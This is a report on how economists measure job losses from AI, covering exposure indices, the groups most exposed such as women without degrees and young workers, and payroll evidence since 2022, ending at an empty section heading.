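# Job Losses from AI: Which Groups Bear Them and What Social Damage Follows

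## What job displacement is and how economists measure its effects

Job displacement is the loss of a job because an employer has cut, moved or closed the position, rather than for reasons personal to the worker. It is an ordinary part of a market economy, in which firms fail, factories relocate, and machines or cheaper suppliers take over work. Economists began measuring its long-run effects in detail in the 1980s and 1990s. They returned to the subject to study the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on the workers and places that made competing goods. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the same questions have come up about AI: who loses work, what happens afterwards to their earnings, families, health and politics, and which kinds of help do any good. Most of the evidence on what follows a job loss still comes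 from studies of imports, factory closures and industrial robots. How far it applies to AI depends on what those studies measured and which groups they compared.

### Exposed jobs, displaced workers and missing entrants

People who talk about AI "taking jobs" often do not distinguish between a job that AI could do, a worker who loses a job, and a job seeker whom nobody hires.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If a paralegal's work consisted of ten equally long tasks and AI could handle six, the exposure would be 60%. Exposure measures only technical potential. The law firm may not have bought the software, or its clients may insist on a person. The paralegal may also hand the six tasks to AI and take on more cases. Economists call this complementary use, and they call it automating use when AI does the task in place of a worker.

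Displacement happens to a particular person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official US count in *Worker Displacement* (2026). Every two years since 1984, government interviewers have asked people aged 20 and over whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. The count excludes people whose seasonal job ended or whose own business failed. It found 7.4 million displaced workers in 2023–25, up from 6.3 million in the 2021–23 survey. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years, and 44% of that group gave an abolished position or shift as the reason. The listed reasons do not include technology. A clerk whose employer bought software to do her work would presumably choose "position abolished", and so would a clerk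 who lost her job in a merger, so the survey cannot be used to count jobs lost to AI.

Entrants, people looking for a first job, can be badly hurt without appearing in that survey, because they had no job to lose. This matters more for AI than it did for factory closures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, traced the weak employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI mainly to reduced hiring. Separations, meaning departures of any kind, fell among these workers at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

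A firm's headcount can fall by a hundred because it stops hiring, doesn't replace people who leave, or lays people off. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, stress that these responses affect workers differently even when the final headcount is the same. They also concede that the public data they use cannot distinguish first-time job seekers from young people who already had work.

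### Why exposure alone does not predict job loss

Automation reduces the demand for workers by taking over tasks, but it also lowers costs, which can increase demand for workers by raising sales and creating new tasks for people. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), calls these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. "Task replacement" is a less misleading name for the first, because a machine can take over a task without anyone losing a job.

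Suppose an industry employs 100 translators, AI doubles what each can finish in a day, and competition halves the price. If customers respond by ordering 50% more, 75 translators can do the work. If orders double, all 100 are still needed, and if orders triple, the industry needs 150. Employment grows only if each 1% cut in price brings more than 1% in extra sales, which economists call a price elasticity of demand above one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is.

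The example assumes that a translator still handles every order. Once AI can do the whole job alone, more orders will not bring the translators back, and new work has to come from somewhere else. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models both possibilities in a Latin American economy where the price of imported AI falls by 1%. Where AI substituted for workers in the formal sector (registered jobs with legal protection), demand for them weakened and more people worked informally. Where AI complemented them, formal employment and wages grew. Because the model assumes each case rather than testing which one holds, it shows only that the same price cut can have opposite effects.

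New tasks are the other source of relief, and historically a large one. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite research finding that most current US employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones, or open in the same towns, so total employment can rise while many displaced workers never recover.

In the payroll data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations. Both figures are probably too high because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. Still, it would be hard to guess from the exposure scores alone that employment in the most exposed group had grown at all.

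### Comparing displaced workers with workers who stayed

To measure the earnings someone lost to a layoff, a researcher needs to know what that person would have earned without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the model for this work. It uses quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania workers, limited to people with at least six years at the same firm. The state's records did not give the reason anyone left, so to avoid mixing layoffs with resignations and dismissals for poor work, the paper looks at people who left firms whose employment had dropped at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. Most departures from such firms are probably involuntary.

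The calculation is called a difference-in-differences. Workers who lost jobs at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars, and workers who stayed with their firms had earned $24,672. By 1986 the displaced workers averaged $19,759 and those who stayed averaged $27,767. The gap had grown from about $2,800 to about $8,000, so the estimated loss is roughly $5,200 a year. Comparing only the displaced workers' earnings before and after would have put the loss at about $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they would otherwise have had.

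These estimates depend on the assumption that the earnings gap would have stayed the same if nobody had lost a job. Jacobson and colleagues had some grounds for this, since the gap was fairly steady for years before the layoffs. It began to widen a year or two before workers left, as failing firms cut overtime and temporarily laid people off, so the comparison starts from the 1970s rather than the last year on the job. Employers may also choose their weaker workers to let go, and studying mass layoffs reduces that problem without removing it. The study also excluded about a quarter of those who left because they never again had earnings in the Pennsylvania records. Some had moved away, but others were surely out of work, and including them all would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

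Later researchers have disagreed about who belongs in the comparison group. Jacobson and colleagues used only people who stayed continuously employed, and *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* starts from that restriction. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) argues for including anyone who kept their job in a given year, even if they lost it later, because workers who escape one layoff may still be caught in another. The argument for the stricter group is that comparing displaced workers with people who are about to be laid off themselves may not be very informative. The stricter group will tend to produce larger estimated losses, since it compares displaced workers with people who were never laid off. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) matches each displaced worker to three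 others who looked similar before the layoff. This method also works only if nothing unrecorded about the workers affected both their earnings and their chances of being laid off.

AI raises two further measurement problems. New entrants to the job market have no previous earnings to compare against. And if AI lowers pay across a whole occupation, workers who keep their jobs also lose, so comparing laid-off workers with them understates the damage. Jacobson and colleagues noted a smaller version of this second problem in their earlier working paper, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), where they warned against comparing displaced workers only with coworkers who kept their jobs at the same shrinking firm.

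### Comparing hard-hit places with lightly hit ones

A layoff also affects people who never worked for the firm, such as the owner of a nearby diner. Economists measure these effects by comparing places. In the United States the usual unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties in which most people both live and work. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) uses the 722 zones that cover the mainland.

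They score each zone's exposure to Chinese imports with a shift-share measure, which weights the shock to each industry by that industry's share of local jobs:

Zone's score = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × rise in the industry's import penetration)

Import penetration is imports of a good as a share of all of that good bought in the country. If Americans buy $10 billion of furniture a year and Chinese furniture imports grow by $5 billion, import penetration rises by 50 percentage points. (Autor and colleagues divide by the size of the market at the start, so that later changes in it do not muddy the figure.)

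If furniture were the only industry China entered, a town with 10% of its jobs in furniture would score 0.10 × 50 = 5, and a town with 1% would score 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. These numbers are extreme, since the average zone's score rose by only about one point a decade. The researchers then ask whether outcomes such as employment or marriage worsened more where the score was higher.

The job shares must come from before the shock, or the formula would understate exposure in a town whose factories had already closed. Towns with more factories of any kind also tend to score higher, and manufacturing has been shrinking for many reasons. If the 10% town has more industry than the 1% town, some of the difference in their outcomes may come from the general decline of manufacturing rather than from trade with China. Autor and colleagues therefore control for the manufacturing share, which in effect compares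 a furniture town with, say, a food-processing town that has just as many factory jobs.

US imports are an unreliable measure of China's effect because they also depend on conditions in the United States. American furniture makers might have fallen behind through their own mistakes, and imports filled the gap. Or a housing boom might have raised both furniture imports and furniture jobs, hiding the harm. Economists can address this with an instrument, a variable that moves with the suspect one but should be linked to the outcome only through it. Autor and colleagues use the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If those countries are also importing more Chinese furniture, the likely cause is rising productivity in China rather than a weakness specific to American firms. The analysis keeps only the part of US exposure that the foreign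 figures predict. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) explain in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that this excludes supply and demand shocks specific to the United States. It does not exclude a change that hit the same industry in every rich country at once. Reassuringly, the zones that Chinese imports later hit hardest showed no such employment losses in the 1980s.

These studies measure relative effects. Suppose employment falls by 6 points in the furniture town and 2 points in the other. The method attributes the 4-point difference to the difference in exposure. A term for the decade absorbs the 2 points that both towns lost, along with any other change common to all places. Those 2 points might come from a recession or from the import shock itself, through lower spending across the country. Cheaper goods might also be adding jobs everywhere, and the method would miss that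 too. Scaling the local estimate up to a national total assumes that all such common effects of imports are zero. If laid-off furniture workers find jobs in the other town, the gap between the two also exaggerates the loss.

Researchers have started applying the same formula to AI. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that its exposure scores are predictions rather than observed adoption, and that commuting, migration and supply chains can carry a shock from one region to its neighbors. An equivalent of the foreign-imports instrument is hard to find. AI tools and higher interest rates both reached most rich countries at about the same time, so trends abroad do little to separate their effects.

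### Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones

When a technology is too new for economists to have long earnings histories, they compare occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the occupations of several million workers into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment monthly. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which serves as a check because an industry slump, such as one in software, would be expected to hit them too.

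Meng and Chen fold the same check into a single number:

Relative change = (change for young workers in exposed jobs − change for young workers in other jobs) − (change for older workers in exposed jobs − change for older workers in other jobs)

Each change is measured in the logarithm of employment, so the estimate of −0.127 from a national household survey means a relative drop of about 12%. The drop was entirely relative, because the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed in that survey. The result does not mean that 12% of young workers lost their jobs, since it measures a relative decline rather than an absolute one, and employment figures do not count layoffs.

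The main weakness of comparing exposed occupations with others is that they differ in more than their exposure. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) raises as a central concern that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy. Meng and Chen offer some support for this concern. They ran the same comparison on the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before generative AI, and found gaps of similar size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own findings descriptive, not causal.

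### The order of a forecast

Each step in forecasting AI's damage depends on the one before it, so an exposure score that overstates job loss by half will inflate every later figure. An analyst first scores occupations for exposure and finds out who works in them, then checks the scores against employment data, counting layoffs separately from missing hires. The next step is to estimate how much displaced workers lose and which of them recover, starting with the Pennsylvania method. The analyst then maps the likely losses by commuting zone and uses the map to predict effects on marriage and children, health and deaths, and votes. Remedies come last because they depend on the type of loss. For example, topping up the lower wage in a laid-off clerk's next job doesn't help a graduate who was never hired as a clerk.

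## Measuring which groups hold the jobs AI can do

Researchers calculate an occupation's exposure score by rating how far AI could speed up each of its tasks and averaging the ratings. They then look up who works in each occupation to calculate scores for groups such as women, graduates or Filipinos. The arithmetic is easy, so most disputes are about the ratings. Recent studies often take their ratings from a 2023 study of US occupations or from the 2025 index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

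### Rating an occupation's tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the US ratings. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They took their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A rater imagines a worker of average skill who has access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and chooses one of three labels:

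- No exposure: the AI would save less than half the time, or the result would be worse.
- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone would cut the time by at least half, with no loss of quality.
- Exposure with added software: the chatbot alone would not save that much, but someone could build a program on top of it that would, such as one that searches a company's own files.

"No loss of quality" means that the person receiving the work would not notice, or would not care, that AI had helped. The main score, called beta, is then:

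Beta = share of tasks with direct exposure + 0.5 × share of tasks exposed with added software

The half weight allows for the extra cost of building the software.

Translators show how the sum works. O\*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* page has 17 tasks, from translating speech and proofreading to training other translators and traveling with tourists. The human raters scored the occupation at 76.5% for direct exposure alone and 82.4% for beta. Those figures fit a split of 13 tasks with direct exposure, two that need added software and two with no exposure:

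Direct exposure alone = 13 ÷ 17 = 76.5%

Beta = (13 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 17 = 82.4%

That looks generous. At least five of the 17 tasks seem to need a person: keeping clients' information confidential, supervising other translators, traveling with tourists, explaining an interpreter's role to parents and school staff, and agreeing on fees with clients. If only four tasks got less than full marks, the raters must have decided that a chatbot could halve the time for at least one of these five. The list of tasks may have changed a little since 2023. One reason for the generous rating may be that raters mostly labeled general activities without knowing the occupation. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions", which O\*NET assigns both to casino cashiers, who hand over cash, and to online merchants, who need only a computer.

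Beta also depends on how the tasks are weighted. O\*NET marks eight of the translators' tasks as core and nine as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double for some of their results. Doing the same for translators would put beta between 76% and 88%, depending on which four tasks fell short.

The estimated share of all US workers in highly exposed jobs depends heavily on how software that had not yet been built is counted. Judging by chatbots alone, human raters put 3% of workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. That figure rises to about 19% when exposure through added software is given half weight, and to as high as 49% when it is given full weight. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers, had no exposed tasks.

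### Scores that use records of actual AI use

Anthropic combines the beta ratings with records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. A task counts as covered only if the 2023 ratings mark it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. Anthropic gives full weight to use that automates a task and half weight to use that complements the worker. It then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

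The result, which Anthropic calls observed exposure, is far lower than beta. For computing and mathematical occupations, beta is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers score 67%. Observed exposure is zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Legal and procedural requirements probably explain some of the gap between the two measures. For example, authorizing drug refills has the highest possible score in the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it.

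Anthropic expects the gap between beta and observed exposure to close as AI improves and more firms adopt it, but any estimate of how fast it will close is also a forecast. An analyst who uses beta alone assumes that the gap closes completely, and one who uses observed exposure alone assumes that nobody finds new uses for AI.

Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with Bureau of Labor Statistics job projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while beta alone shows no such relationship. This is weak support for the measure because the relationship is slight, the projections are forecasts rather than outcomes, and Anthropic concedes that past projections have added little predictive value beyond extending the existing trend.

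Claude's users are also an unrepresentative sample of workers, since so many of them use it to write code. Other companies' records help a little. Mestre Gascon, Naya Pons and colleagues (2025) describe a similar index that Microsoft researchers built from more than 200,000 conversations with the company's AI assistant. Computing also scored high on that index, along with administration, sales and finance.

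Counting complementary use at half weight is a crude adjustment. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries by whether automation is economically feasible there and whether it would replace workers, assist them, or could do either. The scores cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI. In every country, tasks where automation would only replace workers outnumber tasks where it would only assist them. But roughly half of all exposed tasks fall in the "either" category, where whether the worker gains or loses depends on the employer's choice rather than the content of the task.

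The classifications are one model's judgments, but Garg and colleagues tested them against surveys of firms. In 11 of 12 countries, their scores were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. This supports adjusting scores for local conditions, but it doesn't show whether firms that adopted the technology replaced any workers.

### Exposed workers in the United States

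Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who had none, using a household survey from the months just before ChatGPT's release. Exposed workers were 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earned 47% more on average. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the exposed group and 4.5% of the unexposed group. Exposed workers were also older, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian, so workers of other races must have made up a smaller share of the exposed group.

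The 2023 ratings also generally rise with education. Eloundou and colleagues found an average beta of 10% for occupations that require no formal credential, 20% for those that require a high school diploma, 47% for those that require a bachelor's degree and 41% for those that require a doctoral or professional degree. The figures group occupations by the education they normally require, so a graduate who works as a bartender gets the score for bartenders.

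Exposed workers include people in lower-paid jobs as well as well-paid professionals. Occupations that typically require some college but no degree have a beta of 39%, and their median income, about $41,000, is below that of occupations open to high school graduates. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers are near the top of Anthropic's ranking, along with programmers and financial analysts. The 47% premium is an average across workers whose pay differs widely, and whose savings probably do too.

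### Women's and men's exposure across countries

Other countries classify occupations differently from the United States, so the ILO based its 2025 index (Working Paper 140) on the international classification. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. ILO researchers began with 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers then trained a model to predict scores for other tasks.

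The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels. In *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a European Union summary, Párraga Pérez (2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers have some exposure but only 3.3% are at the top level. Aix-Marseille University's summary puts the exposed share at 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Men and women differ most visibly at the top level. Harrington reports in *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that this level contains nearly one in ten of the jobs women hold in high-income countries.

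Murugan and colleagues combined the ILO's scores with its employment figures for 141 countries. A country's score is an average weighted by employment:

National score = sum over all occupations of (occupation's exposure score × its share of the country's jobs)

They repeated the calculation separately for women and men in the 138 countries with reliable figures for both. Each occupation has the same score whoever does it, so any gap comes entirely from women and men doing different jobs. Women were more exposed in 126 of the 138 countries, and the median gap was 13.7% of the country's overall score.

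| Measure | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the ILO's top exposure level, worldwide | 4.7% | 2.4% | Aix-Marseille University |
| Jobs at the top level, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% | Harrington |
| Average exposure score, Jamaica | 0.317 | 0.228 | Murugan and colleagues |
| Average exposure score, Philippines | 0.296 | 0.221 | Murugan and colleagues |
| Average exposure score, India | 0.200 | 0.224 | Murugan and colleagues |
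| Average exposure score, Pakistan | 0.197 | 0.234 | Murugan and colleagues |

The exceptions are mostly countries where women work in farming and household enterprises. Women in India and Pakistan score lower than men because fewer of them have office jobs, so their lower scores don't mean their work is secure. Across all 138 countries, differences in how many women and men do white-collar and sales work account for about 88% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

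An ILO brief from March 2026 similarly found women more exposed than men in 88% of countries. It also found that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones (Manila Bulletin, 2026). The two country counts are not fully independent, because Murugan and colleagues took both their exposure scores and their employment figures from the ILO.

An OECD report cited by Mestre Gascon and colleagues found that women and men have about the same average exposure to AI. But women were overrepresented in administrative jobs that AI could largely automate, and underrepresented in technical jobs where AI is more likely to help. Garg and colleagues likewise find that women are more often in occupations where automation would replace workers, though the gap reverses in high-income countries when they score industries instead of occupations. The argument that women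 face more risk is therefore stronger when it is based on the kind of exposure they have rather than the amount.

Occupational scores also leave out contract type, pay, how much workers use AI, and bias in how their AI use is judged. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that employers are more likely to cut part-time, fixed-term and low-paid jobs when AI can do the work, and that women hold more of those jobs. They add that women use generative AI less, and cite a study in which UK evaluators who saw identical AI-assisted CVs were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. However, they restate the ILO's ratio as female-dominated jobs being "twice as likely to be replaced", although the ILO measured only exposure.

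### Why offices now and factories before

Industrial robots took over welding, painting and lifting from factory workers who were mostly men, while language models read and write. The occupations at risk from the two technologies are close to opposites. In their 2023 ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that beta was negatively correlated with older scores for robots and for routine manual work. Occupations in which writing and programming were more important tended to score higher on beta.

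Murugan and colleagues took the five job characteristics most closely associated with high exposure, such as working with computers and understanding written text, and the five associated with low exposure, such as trunk strength and stamina. They subtracted the physical average from the cognitive one, and the difference explained 97% of the variation in exposure between countries. An AI exposure score is therefore roughly a measure of how much of the work happens at a desk. Women in most countries do more of the clerical work, and graduates do more of nearly every other kind of desk work, so both groups almost inevitably get higher exposure scores.

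Office automation isn't new, and beta is positively correlated with older scores for exposure to ordinary software. But the exposed work now extends well beyond routine clerical tasks. The workers in the classic studies of robots and Chinese imports therefore differed from those in AI-exposed jobs, which matters when analysts use those studies to predict which regions will suffer.

### Where the scores go wrong

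The ratings go out of date quickly. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to imagine a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no facts from the past year. They also found lower exposure in occupations that depend on science and critical thinking, a finding that is unlikely to hold for 2026 models.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much AI has improved. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents (systems that carry out work in many steps by themselves) on real freelance projects that people had been paid to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 41.3%. Freelance projects are not jobs, and the index covers only remote work. But the test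 is much harder than the one behind beta, in which AI only had to halve the time a person spent on a single task.

Old ratings probably distort comparisons among office jobs more than comparisons between office and manual work. A stonemason's score is unlikely to change much when chatbots improve, but accountants, proofreaders and lawyers are all likely to be moving toward the top of the scale, so differences between their 2023 scores are less informative than they used to be. Anthropic's usage measure has the same weakness because it leaves out any task that the 2023 ratings marked as infeasible, even if people now often use Claude for it.

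Averaging over an occupation also hides differences between its workers. If a senior translator spends half the week supervising and meeting clients, and AI can speed up only the other half, her exposure is about 50%. A junior colleague who drafts and proofreads all week has an exposure close to 100%. Both are assigned the published beta for translators, 82%. The index therefore cannot identify inexperienced workers within an occupation, the group whose employment has weakened since 2022 in the US payroll records. Averaging also explains how Anthropic can find that exposed workers are older on average while the early signs of harm are among the young.

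An average also treats each task as independent of the others. If AI can do nine of a pharmacist's ten tasks but the law requires a person for the tenth, the pharmacy still needs pharmacists, though perhaps fewer. Anthropic cites a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which employment may not fall until AI can do every task in a job. If that is right, a rise in exposure from 60% to 80% could affect employment much less than a rise from 95% to 100%.

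Finally, the indices disagree, and the size of the disagreement depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. In the 2023 study, human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 chose the same label only about two-thirds of the time. When tasks that need added software are counted in full, the human raters scored 15 occupations as completely exposed and GPT-4 scored 86. On direct exposure alone, GPT-4 put mathematicians at 100%, while the human raters gave their highest score to translators.

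Exposure indices disagree much less when occupations are grouped broadly. Murugan and colleagues compared the ILO's scores with Eloundou and colleagues' across 40 groups of occupations and found a correlation of 0.95, and the two sets of scores ranked countries almost identically. But one of those groups contains both lawyers and musicians, and any two indices that score office work as more exposed than construction will agree at that level. Applying one country's ranking to another is riskier. Garg and colleagues found that their ranking of occupations in a typical high-income country had a correlation of 0.95 with the US ranking, but the correlation for a typical low-income country was only 0.76, because firms there often lack the machinery and digital records that automation needs. An analyst can safely say that clerks are more exposed than construction workers in the United States, but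 whether accountants are more exposed than translators, or whether a US ranking describes Burundi, depends on the index chosen.

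## Checking exposure against job losses since 2022

If exposure scores predict job losses, employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have weakened most in the highest-scoring occupations. Across workers of all ages, the difference between high- and low-scoring occupations is slight. It is large for people in their early twenties, at least in payroll data, but researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

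### Six findings from payroll records

The most detailed US evidence comes from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls covering more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers filled gaps where they could from the same worker's other months. The sample includes too many workers from large firms, factories and wholesalers, and too few from shops and restaurants.

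They based their five exposure groups on beta, using GPT-4's ratings rather than the human ones. Their second measure uses Anthropic's records of Claude use.

They find that AI has not caused widespread job loss. They also find a 19% shortfall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations, relative to less exposed occupations, but no similar shortfall among experienced workers.

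The 19% is a shortfall relative to growth in less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost work. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 had jobs in the two most exposed groups and 43 had jobs in the others. By June 2026 the 57 had become 51 and the 43 had become 47, so the total had fallen only from 100 to 98. If the 57 had grown at the same rate as the 43, it would have reached 63, and 51 is 19% below that. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a carer instead widens this gap even though she has work, because she lowers the first count and raises the second. Even so, 98 is a poor result when employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

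Third, the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Fourth, the gap comes from hiring, which has slowed for workers of all ages since 2022, but more for young people in the exposed occupations.

The fifth finding comes closest to identifying a mechanism. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by the share of their Claude use that automated work rather than complemented it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation above the average share. This relationship weakened with age and almost vanished for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear link with young workers' employment and a small positive one with that of workers over 40. One weakness is that Claude itself sorted the conversations into the two kinds.

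The researchers suggest that AI is better at codified knowledge, which textbooks and manuals teach, than at tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs.

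Finally, base pay has barely responded to AI exposure. Starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure. Pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for people of all ages who stayed at the same firm. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers could have cut those without the cuts appearing in the study's data.

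### Other explanations for the young workers' gap

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations boomed during the pandemic compared with the least exposed fifth. The difference rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of the boom explains only the first 13 points of the fall, because the difference was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and kept falling for more than three years.

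Other possible causes are higher interest rates, which slowed hiring from 2022, and remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. The researchers tested both by comparing occupations that were similar in these respects. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

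| Occupations compared | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no adjustment | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Similar amount of remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Similar share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Similar in all three respects | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work hardly changes the result. Adjusting for education cuts it by half or more, and the estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rule out zero at the usual 5% standard. If graduates' prospects have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are the better guide to AI's effect. But if AI hurts young graduates because it can supply the knowledge that degrees teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The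 researchers treat the two sets of figures as the ends of a range.

Their other evidence on education is mixed. Where fewer than 30% of an occupation's workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, which a problem confined to graduates can't explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell whether or not the occupation was highly exposed, and the differences were small. The AI explanation doesn't easily account for this, since these occupations include many of the jobs that AI should affect most.

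The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths is 2.2 points for 2022–24, with a margin of error that includes zero. The payroll figure for the same years is 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Their results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, and counting them without weights raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points.

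Applying the 19% to all young Americans would therefore be a mistake, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample, particularly small new ones. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede that one of their earlier tests, which compares jobs within the same firm, has become less reliable. Its results still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices. Previous versions of the study took their headline figures, 13% and then 16%, from that kind of comparison.

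### Women without degrees in exposed jobs

The payroll study found steeper average declines for young women than for young men. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organization, covers men and women of all ages. It uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how far generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. A local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), lists scores of 0.70 for construction laborers, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.09 for accountants.

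Each extra point on the exposure scale was associated with 6.3% more employment growth for men and 0.2% more for women. In Pew's model, men's employment fell 4.9% in the least exposed occupations and rose 17.8% in the most exposed, while women's employment hardly changed in either group.

The difference comes from workers without a bachelor's degree, as Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports:

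| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

These percentages compare occupations. Bank tellers score about one point above construction laborers, so the model implies that employment of women with at most a high school diploma grew about 9% less in a job like a teller's than in one like a laborer's. The men's gains in exposed jobs affect few people, because most men without degrees work in low-exposure jobs such as driving, construction and moving freight. Women with the same schooling are more often secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

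AI alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because Pew compared men and women within the same occupation, and software that takes over a receptionist's tasks should displace male receptionists too. Men may be moving into these occupations, or doing different work under the same job title. Pew's "before" period also ends in 2019, so the comparison includes the pandemic's effects on office work and child care. Smith's analysis establishes only an association, but it is consistent with one result in the payroll data. In occupations with few graduates, employment in the exposed jobs fell behind among workers up to age 30, not just 25, so experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

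### Studies that find small effects or none

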